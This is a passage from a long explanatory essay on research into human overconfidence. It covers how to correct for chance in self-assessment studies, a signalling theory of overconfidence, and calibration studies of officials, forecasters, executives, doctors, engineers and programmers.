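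If "equally" means assuming the same amount of chance in scores and self-estimates, the result could depend heavily on that assumption. The previous section's example, in which the two are equally spread out and correlate at .3, shows why. Suppose chance alone keeps that correlation below 1. The table shows what follows from dividing the chance variance between them in different ways.

| Where the chance lies | Rise in self-estimate per 1-point rise in ability | Reliability this implies for the test | Who is more overconfident? |
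|---|---|---|---|
| All in self-estimates | 0.30 | 1.00 | Less able people |
| Twice as much in self-estimates | 0.52 | .58 | Less able people |
| Equal amounts in both | 1.00 | .30 | Neither |
| Twice as much in scores | 1.93 | .16 | Abler people |
| All in scores | 3.33 | .09 | Abler people |

Overconfidence falls as ability rises if self-estimates rise by less than a point for each extra point of ability, and grows if they rise by more. The same data can support either conclusion, depending on how much chance is assumed to affect each measure. Assuming that chance affects scores and self-estimates equally supports neither conclusion in this example, but only because the two have the same spread. The same assumption makes abler people look more overconfident where self-estimates vary more than scores, and less overconfident where they vary less.

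Researchers don't have to guess the ratio if they know the test's reliability. They can divide the observed rise in self-estimates (0.30 here) by that reliability. Abler people are more overconfident only if the result is above 1, which here requires a very low reliability, below .30. Even the short matrix test that Li and colleagues gave people twice had a reliability of .55. With a reliability of .8, self-estimates would rise by 0.38 for each extra point of ability, and less able people would be clearly more overconfident. With a reliability of .17, as in Krueger and Mueller's hard test, abler people would be more overconfident, but a test that noisy is a poor basis for any conclusion about ability.

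With a reliability of .8, the self-estimates in this example would contain more than four times as much unexplained variation as the scores. That is plausible, because much of the variation in self-estimates has causes other than momentary chance. Narcissists and extraverts, for example, tend to rate themselves higher than their ability warrants. A method that treats all this variation as chance and divides it equally between the self-estimates and the scores would wrongly attribute some of it to the test.

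Another difficulty, Feld and colleagues point out, is that people who estimate their scores after the test, as they did in the 1999 studies, know something about how lucky they were. A student who happened to revise the right chapter will score higher and also estimate a higher score. This shared luck makes estimates follow scores more closely than they follow ability. A correction that assumes chance affects scores and estimates independently will make more able people look more overconfident than they are.

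In the Maastricht class, the less able students appear more overconfident, as usual, however chance is divided between predictions and grades. The students' predictions varied much less than their grades, with standard deviations of 0.86 and 2.01. The published averages and spreads imply that predictions rose by about 0.2 points per point of skill if all the chance was in the predictions, and by about 0.8 if it was all in the grades. Both figures are below 1, which means that predictions rose more slowly than skill. Grouping students by their predictions also gives the usual result, that the more confident students overestimated themselves less, because those who predicted a grade one point higher got about 1.3 points more. With only 67 students, the true increase could be somewhat below 1 point, but the first-year grades give separate evidence for the same conclusion.

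In the same October 2025 talk, Dunning complained that critics who call the effect statistical noise tend not to realise that "there is an established literature" on correcting for it. He is right that such corrections exist, and the one by Feld and colleagues is among the best. But they mainly account for luck on the test. They don't show that the remaining gap comes from a lack of insight, and corrections based on different assumptions about chance can still give different results.

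### Overconfidence as a signal of ability

Dawson and de Meza's theory would explain why abler people might be more overconfident. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since a person who believes her own boast won't look nervous. Dawson and de Meza ask why anyone would believe such boasts if everybody exaggerates. They answer that inflated self-belief is harmful to the person who holds it, and that able people can bear the harm more easily.

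Some researchers compare overconfidence to a peacock's tail. A large tail takes energy to grow and makes it harder to escape predators, so only a healthy bird can survive with one, and peahens can treat it as evidence of health. Similarly, a novice driver who is certain of her skill will probably crash, while a nearly expert driver who is equally certain is much less likely to. Able people may also gain more from looking able, because confidence might get someone a job but ability determines how far they go in it.

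Suppose, using invented numbers, that being thought highly able is worth 5 to an able person and 4 to a less able one. Inflated self-belief also leads to bad decisions, through which the able person loses 2 and the less able person loses 6. Overconfidence then leaves the able person 3 better off and the less able person 2 worse off, so only able people have a reason to be overconfident, and others can take confidence as a sign of ability. If both lost only 2 from bad decisions, both would gain from overconfidence, and others could not use confidence to tell who was able.

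On this theory, able people can't just be accurate about their own ability, because less able people could copy that level of confidence with little harm to themselves. As de Meza says in the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, "unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated". The theory is that evolution built this tendency in, so people don't need to plan it.

The theory also covers loss aversion, people's tendency to dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. Loss aversion makes people cautious, which prevents some of the damage from overconfidence. This caution is usually hidden, so it doesn't spoil the impression of confidence. It can't prevent all the damage, or confidence would stop being a believable signal. Dawson thinks the theory explains why men tend to be more overconfident than women, since men historically had more need to advertise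 qualities that are hard to see, such as status, but upbringing could produce the same difference.

The central assumption is plausible for driving but less obviously true elsewhere. Able people often make bigger decisions, and an overconfident chief executive can do more damage than an overconfident clerk. The theory also gets little support from the fact that confident people perform better on average. That will happen whenever people have some idea of their own ability, whether or not confidence evolved to impress others.

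Chess is a particular problem for the theory that overconfidence grows with ability. Using one of the most precise measures of skill available, Heck and colleagues found that weaker players overrate themselves more than stronger ones. Players have less need to signal their ability when their ratings are public, but that shouldn't reverse an evolved tendency for stronger players to be more overconfident.

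Other evidence fits part of the theory. Burks and colleagues found that truck drivers who liked to dominate others ranked themselves higher, which suggests that some people are overconfident because they want to impress. But people who want to impress others don't necessarily have more ability.

### What the methods agree on

Self-estimates generally rise with ability, even where they rise too slowly to match it. None of these methods supports the popular idea that the least able people think most highly of themselves. Researchers on both sides also accept that luck makes the usual graph exaggerate low scorers' overconfidence.

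The results differ on what remains once luck is removed. The studies that best protected against luck, which used earlier grades, many childhood tests or chess ratings, all found some version of the usual pattern. However, the childhood study tested how closely self-assessments followed ability rather than just who overestimated themselves most. The best chess players were accurate on average, and the best Maastricht students slightly underestimated their grades. Dawson and de Meza's result is the exception, and it would be more convincing if it held up with a separate measure of ability. The evidence so far suggests that very able people usually think highly of their ability, mostly because it is high.

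## Are experts too sure of what they know?

Overprecision, being too sure of a particular fact or forecast, may be what people mean when they call an economist or a doctor arrogant. Most groups of experts that researchers have tested make this mistake, but a few professions are well calibrated or even too cautious. Non-experts who answer the same questions are usually at least as overconfident as the experts.

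### Experts and novices on the same questions

Experts differ from other people in age, education and other ways besides knowledge. To get round this, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested two groups, each as experts on one subject and novices on another. They put 40 questions to 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university. Participants answered each question with a range they were 90% sure contained the correct answer.

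Half the questions in each set asked for percentages, such as the share of the university's students who came from San Diego (24%). On these questions, people's ranges contained the right answer 44% of the time in their own subject and 41% of the time outside it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experts did know more, in that the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth. That alone should have raised their hit rate, but they also gave narrower ranges, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

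An invented example shows how this happens. A novice answers five questions with ranges 20 points wide, and the midpoints are off by 4, 8, 16, 20 and 30 points. A range contains the truth if its midpoint is off by no more than half its width, which here is 10 points, so she gets two hits. An expert's midpoints are off by half as much, at 2, 4, 8, 10 and 15 points. He would get four hits with ranges as wide as hers, but he makes his only 10 points wide and gets two, so his extra knowledge makes his answers more precise without making them right more often.

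His ranges are still more useful than hers because they are half as wide and no less reliable, but he is wrong to say he is 90% sure of them.

The other questions were about quantities, such as IBM's total revenue. People did slightly better on their own subject, with a hit rate of 43% versus 36%, mainly because the students gave ranges that were much too narrow for the IT industry questions. The answers to those questions averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students couldn't make their ranges wide enough for such large numbers. They therefore treat this result as an exception, but it could also mean that knowledge sometimes reduces overconfidence a little.

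McKenzie and colleagues describe a study by Önkal and colleagues that compared professional currency forecasters with well-informed amateurs. The professionals were better at predicting which way exchange rates would move, but when either group gave ranges they were 90% sure of, the ranges contained the actual rate only 40% to 56% of the time. Other comparisons have had mixed results. Graduate finance students were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates were. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell within experts' 75% ranges, but that non-experts were even more overconfident, including those who were good with numbers. That survey covered only four outcomes of a single pandemic, so one unexpectedly bad year could have thrown off the forecasts for all four.

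McKenzie and colleagues also asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with midpoints closer to the truth. But they thought the experts' hit rate would be about 75% and the novices' 48%, when the real figures were 44% and 41%. If people expect experts to be much better calibrated than everyone else, they may see ordinary overconfidence in an expert as arrogance.

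### National security officials

The largest study of this kind is Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Between 2015 and 2023, he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, about three quarters of them serving military officers. The officials were studying at four colleges that train people for senior posts, and in most classes over 90% of students took part. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and judged the chance that each was true. Together they made 63,130 judgments.

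When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen classes were overconfident, as were soldiers, civilians, men and women.

Friedman compared the officials with two other groups. One was 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one of the classes. The other came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

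| Stated chance of being true | Officials: actually true | Online respondents: actually true | Good Judgment Project: actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials were about as overconfident as the online respondents, though the comparison is rough because the officials' figures come from all the surveys and the online respondents' from only one. The comparison with the Good Judgment Project is even rougher, because its volunteers answered different questions, could look things up and could revise their forecasts for weeks, while the officials had to answer from memory.

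The officials lost most of the benefit of what they knew by being overconfident. Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were in fact true more often, but their probabilities were too close to 0% or 100%. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain of every judgment.

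The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. They were off by 22 points on statements they gave a 10% chance, of which 32% were true, and by 33 points on statements they gave a 90% chance. To check that the choice of statements didn't cause this, Friedman randomly assigned some officials to see the reverse of what others saw. For example, some judged the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others judged the chances that ISIS had killed more. The two statements can't both be true, so their average probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them.

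Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than false, or that they tend to agree with what they read. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, when it was using them for rockets. Friedman thinks analysts who ask only whether a country is building nuclear weapons are likely to overestimate the probability, and that they should instead weigh every plausible use of the tubes.

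The study is a limited test of expertise. The questions covered military, economic and political affairs around the world, and a naval officer may know little about China's investment programmes. Friedman acknowledges that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, but he argues that quick impressions still matter, because senior officials often decide under pressure and first impressions influence later analysis. Still, the results describe officials' quick answers, and their agencies' considered judgments may be better or worse.

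### Economists, executives and doctors

In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, economists divide 100% probability among possible outcomes, such as growth of 1% to 2% or 2% to 3%. Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. The economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to a summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024).

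That average may hide a difference between long-range and short-range forecasts. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed used the same survey to compare the size of forecasters' errors from 1982 to 2022 with the uncertainty they had stated. For forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times as large as the stated uncertainty implied, so a typical error was about 1.4 to 2 times as large as forecasters expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead, errors were if anything smaller than expected.

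Del Negro's evidence is firmer for economic growth than for inflation, where the results are consistent with good calibration however far ahead the forecasts look. Campbell and Moore count how often forecasters are right, so a near miss counts as a complete failure, whereas Del Negro measures the size of errors, which gives a near miss little weight. Neither method is wrong, but the results together suggest that "economists are overconfident" is too sweeping, and that the evidence of overconfidence is clearest for forecasts of the more distant future.

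Finance executives are overconfident even when forecasting only one year ahead. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market's return over the following year, mostly from chief financial officers. Each executive gave a range that they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of exceeding. If their estimates had been accurate, the return would have landed within the range about 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time.

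The executives' ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points in width. An executive might have said, for example, that the market would return between −2% and 12%. Historically, a range needed to be about 42 points wide to cover the middle 80% of yearly returns. Someone who could predict the coming year's return well could justify a narrower range, but the hit rate shows that these executives could not predict it that well.

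Two features of the survey call for caution. Only 5% to 8% of the executives invited each quarter replied, and the most confident may have been the most likely to reply. Everyone who replied in the same quarter was also forecasting the same year's return, so the thousands of forecasts cover only 40 overlapping one-year periods. A single crash could make nearly everyone wrong at once. For example, none of the 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 gave a range that contained the following year's return. But crashes can't fully explain the misses, because the hit rate was only 59% even in the calmest quarters. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and reported a hit rate of just 24% after mid-2011.

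Doctors can be nearly as confident about hard cases as about easier ones, even when they are much less accurate. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer and colleagues (2013) asked 118 American physicians to diagnose written cases. The physicians got 55% of the easier cases right and only 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. A rating of 6.4 isn't quite the same as a 64% probability, and the researchers chose the harder cases for their difficulty, so the 6% is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary practice.

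These professionals could be too sure of their forecasts without being vain or even optimistic. Campbell and Moore found little sign that economists' forecasts were too optimistic. The executives in the longer study expected an average return of about 5.0%, which is what the market delivered. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found an even clearer case among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, who underrated themselves relative to others while being slightly too sure of their forecasts. When asked in the second year which fifth of the forecasters they belonged to for expertise on each question, they placed themselves below the middle on average (2.4 on a scale of 1 to 5).

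### Professionals who are well calibrated or too cautious

Weather forecasters are the standard counterexample to expert overconfidence. Moore and colleagues describe them as "famously well-calibrated", citing a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) add racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as further examples.

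Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by analysts in the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found that these analysts, unlike Friedman's officials, were systematically underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied. Underconfidence can also lead to bad decisions. If an analyst says 70% when she could safely say 90%, a minister may hesitate to act on something that is very likely.

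Friedman's survey doesn't contradict this result, because it tested quick personal judgments and the Canadian forecasts came from analysts' official work. But the Canadian result doesn't hold for intelligence work in general. Friedman cites a study of 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time, and another of 99 American forecasts, which were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

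Kelly and Mandel note that the Canadian analysts were most underconfident when they were probably under the most pressure to account for their judgments. An analyst who calls an event nearly certain will be blamed if it doesn't happen, while one who calls it "likely" has some protection. The underconfidence may therefore reflect self-protection more than humility, since an analyst could be privately sure of herself and still write a cautious report.

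### How much does feedback explain?

Kelly and Mandel point out that weather forecasters, bettors and bridge players all find out quickly and often whether they were right. A forecaster who says "70%" hundreds of times a year can compare those forecasts with the weather. But doctors may never learn that a patient got a different diagnosis elsewhere, and officials may never know for certain whether they judged another country's intentions correctly.

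But experts can stay overconfident even when they learn the outcomes. Tournament chess players overrate themselves despite years of public ratings. Finance executives can look up each year's stock market return, but Boutros and colleagues found that they learned little from their mistakes. When the return fell outside the range they had predicted, executives widened their next range by only about 2 percentage points, from an average of 12.3. They would have needed ranges of about 40 points to be well calibrated.

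The executives also learned less as they went on. After their first miss they widened their range by 3 points, but by the ninth they didn't widen it at all. Those who were worst calibrated at the start changed least, widening their ranges by 3%, compared with 24% for the best calibrated. Boutros and colleagues explain that people behave this way if they revise their beliefs consistently but start out far too sure of them. For example, an executive convinced that the market is fairly calm will treat one wild year as a fluke.

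A single miss is also easy to excuse. An 80% range should miss one time in five, so an executive whose range misses this year may just have been unlucky. She has to add up her results to see the problem, because without a record she can excuse each miss separately. Over ten forecasts she should expect about two misses, but the average executive would have six or seven.

Another obstacle, according to McKenzie and colleagues, is that a client can see at once that an expert's range is narrow enough to be useful, but may wait years to learn whether it contained the true value. The client would also need many ranges to judge the expert's calibration. Experts are therefore rewarded quickly for being precise, while penalties for being wrong are slow and uncertain.

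People may not be surprised when the right answer falls outside the range they gave. Normally, people who are very sure of an answer are more surprised to learn that it is wrong, which could prompt them to be more careful. Moore and Schatz, in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, found that greater confidence led to greater surprise with some measures of confidence, but not when people expressed their confidence as a range. If surprise is what makes people reconsider, giving too narrow a range may be an especially hard mistake to learn from.

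Good calibration may have causes besides feedback. Weather forecasters earned their reputation largely by predicting the next day's rain, and economists aren't overconfident about the near future either. Short-range forecasts can be checked sooner, which fits the feedback explanation. But for economists they are also easier to get right, because much of a year's economic data is already in by the autumn. The Canadian analysts' calibration is harder to explain by feedback, because according to Kelly and Mandel, analysts rarely get timely or thorough feedback on their performance. Fear of blame is a better explanation for their caution.

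### Do narrow ranges just show a wish to be useful?

Experts who give narrow ranges may be trying to be helpful rather than misjudging their knowledge. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house's sale price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second is right, but many people would still prefer the first. In ordinary life, a range that is almost never wrong is often too wide to be useful. When researchers ask for a 90% range, people may give the sort of range they would give a colleague, without taking the "90%" seriously.

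Good evidence supports part of this objection. McKenzie and colleagues cite studies in which people gave a set of ranges and then estimated how many contained the truth. These estimates fell between the confidence level researchers had asked for and the actual hit rate. Suppose someone gives 90% ranges and then guesses that 65% of them contain the truth, when only 45% do. She doesn't believe her own 90%, so 25 points of the 45-point gap may come from how she understood the task. The other 20 points are real overconfidence.

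Asking people to judge the low and high ends of a range separately also helps. In one comparison, it raised the hit rate for 80% ranges from 39% to 57%.

Kelly and Mandel found that 70 Canadian intelligence analysts were both overconfident and underconfident about the same subject, depending on how they were asked. The analysts estimated the populations of large cities by giving ranges that should have had a 90% chance of containing the true figure. They also judged whether statements comparing two cities' populations were true and said how sure they were. Averaged over tests before and after a training course, their ranges contained the true figure 34 percentage points less often than they should have. But their confidence in their true-or-false answers was 12 points too low. Studies that use only ranges, such as the comparison of IT professionals and students, may therefore make experts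 look more overconfident than other tasks would.

The objection can't explain everything, though. The finance executives gave the low and high ends separately, and the return still fell between them only 36% of the time. Friedman's officials judged whether statements were true instead of giving ranges, so they couldn't make an answer more informative by narrowing it. Trouble with percentages doesn't fully explain their errors either. In some classes, Friedman had officials choose from the verbal phrases that US intelligence agencies recommend, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" to be true were false.

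People can also be overconfident when they assign probabilities to a whole set of possible answers instead of giving a single range. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, uses "overprecision" to mean putting too much probability close to one's favourite answer and too little on answers much further away. Forecasters in the economists' survey assign probabilities in this way, and Campbell and Moore found them too sure.

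Experts who give a narrow range because they want to be helpful can do harm if the listener takes their stated confidence literally. McKenzie and colleagues describe an American manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales to decide how big a new factory should be. Sales exceeded the range, and the factory couldn't meet the demand. The staff may have thought a precise estimate would be more useful, but the company needed to know how far off it might be.

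### Does calibration training work, and does it last?

Since most people don't work out their own hit rates, an obvious remedy is to teach them how overconfident people tend to be. Friedman tried a brief version of this at the start of the survey. He randomly chose 689 officials to read about how overconfident earlier classes had been, which took two minutes on average. Another 643 went straight to the questions.

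The officials who read the material gave probabilities that were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 points for the others. Their Brier scores were also better (0.274 against 0.291), which is a good improvement for two minutes of training. But the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who answered 50% every time, and Friedman tested them only once, immediately after they read the material.

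Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course that takes three or four hours. In one exercise, people imagine choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if their answer is right, and the other pays $1,000 if they win on a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. Someone who says she is 80% sure but would rather spin the wheel is less than 80% sure, so she should lower her figure. In another exercise, people assume that their answer is wrong and explain why.

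After the course, the analysts' ranges were wider and better calibrated. But on the true-or-false questions, where they had already been underconfident, they became even more underconfident. Those who improved most on one task didn't tend to improve most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts generally less confident, without making them better at telling when they should be confident. The study had no comparison group, and most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course.

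The same may be true of Friedman's training. He attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. This kind of training works when people are overconfident, as his officials were, but it may not give them a better sense of which of their judgments to trust.

Older experiments gave little reason to expect lasting benefits from training. Moore and colleagues describe one in which people had 45 minutes of training and then 22 hour-long test sessions, and another with six two-hour sessions. Both reduced overconfidence, but the gains faded and didn't carry over well to other kinds of questions.

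The best evidence that training can have lasting effects comes from the Good Judgment Project. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts about world events, such as whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to an hour of online training, which taught them to consider how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions and to beware of both overconfidence and excessive caution. They also assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to share their reasoning online in teams of about 15. The table shows the volunteers' average confidence minus their accuracy, in percentage points.

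| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Working in a team | 2.8 | 0.7 |

An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, and the benefit lasted through the following year. Most of the change came from lower confidence, though accuracy also rose slightly. Overconfidence was low to begin with, so halving it removed about two points. The forecasters had unusually good conditions, since they could research each question, revise their answers and regularly see their Brier scores and rankings. Untrained forecasters had the same advantages, so these can't explain the difference between the groups, but the advantages may have helped the trained forecasters remember what they had learned.

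Practice alone helped less, since volunteers with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as those with one. Their self-rated expertise on a question also had little relation to their accuracy or calibration. Even in this careful group, forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time, while those made with 95% confidence came true 90%.

The volunteers were well educated (26% had doctorates), but they weren't professionals with reputations to protect, and few workplaces score people's forecasts every week. An employer who wants to try calibration training would first need to know whether its experts are too confident or too cautious. A course that lowers confidence would probably help the finance executives, but it could make the Canadian analysts' reports less useful, because their official forecasts were already too cautious.

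## Do engineers, programmers and scientists overrate themselves and their work?

Technical work provides unusually good evidence of overconfidence because it requires people to put numbers on what they don't know. Physicists publish a margin of error with each measurement, engineers predict when a structure will fail, and programmers estimate how many hours a job will take. Researchers who compare these figures with the actual results usually find overprecision. Surveys also find that many engineers and scientists rank themselves implausibly high. But very few studies compare them with equally educated people in other fields. Historians and lawyers may be just as overconfident, but they seldom state their uncertainty in numbers that anyone can check.

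### Physicists' margins of error

Physicists report constants such as the speed of light as a value plus or minus an error. If these errors are realistic and follow the bell curve, about 68% of published values should lie within one standard error of the truth and about 95% within two. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements with later, far more precise ones and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

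The speed of light is a good example. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), a blog post, reprints Henrion and Fischhoff's graph of measurements from 1875 to 1958 and notes that the values shifted by far more than the error bars. Measurements from 1935 to 1941 agreed closely with one another but were about 17 km/s below the modern value of 299,792 km/s. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776, plus or minus 4, so he was wrong by about four times his stated error. The dip led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing over time.

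One cause was the way physicists calculated the error. According to Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, they often based it on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series shows how much the results vary within one laboratory, but not whether they are all wrong. Suppose a man weighs himself ten times on bathroom scales that read 2 kg too high. His readings differ by only 0.1 kg, so he gives his weight to within 0.1 kg, but he is wrong by 2 kg. Weighing himself another hundred times would make him more certain but no more accurate. To discover the fault he needs different scales, just as physicists need results from other laboratories.

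Another possible cause is that physicists check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. A physicist whose measurement differs from the accepted value will search for a mistake, but may stop searching once the measurement agrees. If the accepted value is wrong, new results will cluster around it. This produces overprecision, but it is hardly arrogance, because the physicist trusts other people's figure over their own.

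After many promising results turned out to be false, particle physicists adopted a rule of claiming a discovery only when the signal is so strong that chance alone would produce it at most about once in 3.5 million tries.

### Seven engineers and an embankment

In the mid-1970s, Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and foundations, to predict the height at which a test embankment on soft clay would collapse. Each engineer gave a best estimate and a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained the actual height.

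Well-calibrated engineers would have expected three or four hits. If such engineers' errors were unrelated, all seven would miss in only one of 128 such tests. But the errors here probably were related, because all seven engineers judged the same clay from the same data, and one odd feature of the site could have misled everyone. The seven misses are therefore closer in weight to one bad result than to seven independent ones.

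Other geotechnical engineers recognise the problem. John Christian's 2004 lecture, *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability*, concludes that experts usually estimate average trends well but understate the uncertainty. Gregory Baecher, who has spent much of his career on risk in dams and levees, recorded 65 of his own probability judgments. A graph of them in the *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture Booklet* (2021) shows that he was overconfident too.

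Baecher's *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023) describes a problem much like the one Youden found in physics. Random errors in soil tests largely cancel out over a large volume of soil. But a test that always reads too high, or a formula that converts its readings wrongly, shifts every prediction in the same direction, and this error doesn't show up in the scatter of the data. An engineer who judges uncertainty by that scatter will be too sure of her answer, even if she is modest.

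### Programmers' estimates

Software developers often give a minimum and a maximum number of hours for each part of a project. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004), in *Better Sure than Safe?*, looked at more than 100 projects from six organisations to see how often the actual hours fell within this range. Developers had given such ranges in about 30% of the projects, but only three projects had records of the actual hours that allowed a comparison. So most of these developers had no way of learning whether their ranges were too narrow.

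Developers in the three projects meant their ranges to be very likely to include the actual hours, but the ranges did so for only 21%, 33% and 44% of activities. Jørgensen and colleagues also studied 13 projects by computer science students. The students gave ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of, and these were right 62% of the time.

The professionals predicted the total hours more accurately. Their totals were wrong by 6% to 15%, while the students' were wrong by 27% on average. But the students' ranges were about twice as wide relative to the size of the task, so they contained the actual figure more often. McKenzie and colleagues likewise found that IT professionals and students each gave narrower ranges on their own subject. The students in the Norwegian study had learned about overconfidence in their course, which may explain some of the difference.

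The professionals were too sure of their estimates, but they didn't exaggerate how fast they could work. If anything, their activities tended to take less time than the minimum they had given.

The second part of the research is a rare comparison of technical and non-technical staff. Twenty people from one e-commerce software company read the specification of a project the company had already finished. Working alone, each estimated how long it would take and gave a 90% range. The project had taken about 2,400 hours.

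| Role | Median estimate (hours) | Ranges that contained 2,400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement managers, who deal with customers and contracts | 1,550 | 2 of 5 |
| User interaction designers | 1,260 | 0 of 5 |
| Project managers | 960 | 0 of 5 |
| Software developers | 660 | 0 of 5 |

The project managers and developers were the technical experts, and their estimates were the least accurate. One developer thought the project would take 220 hours and was 90% sure it would take no more than 400. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the developers went wrong because of their technical knowledge. The developers divided the project into detailed tasks and added up the hours, which left out any work they hadn't foreseen. People who couldn't do this may have compared the whole project with similar past projects, whose hours included unforeseen work.

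This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If the two successful ranges had been distributed at random among the 20 people, both would have gone to non-technical staff about one time in four. The difference in the estimates themselves is less likely to be due to chance, but everyone estimated the same project, which may have been unusual. The developers normally estimated only their own work and had to guess the rest, but this can't fully explain their lower estimates, because the same was true of the interaction designers, whose estimates were much higher.

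### Do programmers mean their ranges literally?

Programmers, like other people asked for ranges, may ignore the confidence level they are given, such as 90%. Jørgensen and colleagues asked four groups of programming students, 105 in all, to estimate the same task with a range they were 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% sure of. The four groups gave ranges of almost exactly the same width, although the 99% group's should have been nearly four times as wide as the 50% group's if the 50% group's were right. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen found that software professionals also tend to ignore the confidence level.

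So a developer whose 90% ranges are too narrow may never have felt 90% sure of them. But this doesn't explain the errors in the three industrial projects, where developers gave a minimum and a maximum without attaching a percentage. The real figure fell outside that range most of the time.

Some developers knowingly give narrow ranges. One told the researchers that managers would take a very wide range as "a total lack of competence", and that he would rather be wrong more often than give a range too wide to mean anything. To test whether managers think this way, Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 software professionals with management experience the records of two imaginary developers, who had both claimed to be 90% sure of their ranges. One gave narrow ranges and was right on three of five tasks, while the other gave wide ranges and was right on four. In a second scenario, two developers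 gave identical ranges and were both right on three of five tasks, but one had claimed to be 90% sure and the other 60%.

The title of a blog post about the research, *Bosses Prefer Overconfident Managers*, sums up the result. Preferring the narrow ranges in the first scenario can be sensible, since they are more informative. In the second scenario, the developer who claimed 90% added only false confidence. If managers reward that, a programmer's overconfidence may reflect what her employer wants to hear more than how highly she thinks of herself.

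### Engineers and researchers who rank themselves

Evidence that technical people overrate themselves, and not just their estimates, comes mostly from surveys. Of these, writers on overconfidence most often cite Todd Zenger's *Why Do Employers Only Reward Extreme Performance?* (1992), which asked engineers at two high-technology companies how their performance compared with their colleagues'. At one company 32% placed themselves in the top 5%, and at the other 42% did.

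Limited information can lead many people to reasonably think they are above average, as the truck driver study showed, but it can't easily explain these figures. If 42 of every 100 engineers say they are in the top 5, at most 5 of them can be right, or about one in eight. An engineer who understood this could reasonably make the claim only if she had much better evidence than most of the others who made it. But she may have been defining performance in a way that flattered her, as people can with any broad ability.

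Employers may also have encouraged the engineers to think so highly of themselves. *Lake Wobegon on the Job*, a blog post, quotes a paper on pay that describes a company where managers rated 95% of the 2,841 employees "Good" or "Superior" and none in the two lowest categories. An engineer who is praised, and doesn't know that nearly everyone else is too, could easily conclude that she is exceptional.

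Engineers aren't unusual in ranking themselves so high. The same paper cites a survey of clerical and technical workers in which 58% placed themselves in the top 10% of people in similar jobs and only about 1% below the median. A survey of 1,088 managers and professionals found an even stronger bias. These surveys differ in their questions and dates, so they can't show which occupation is the most conceited.

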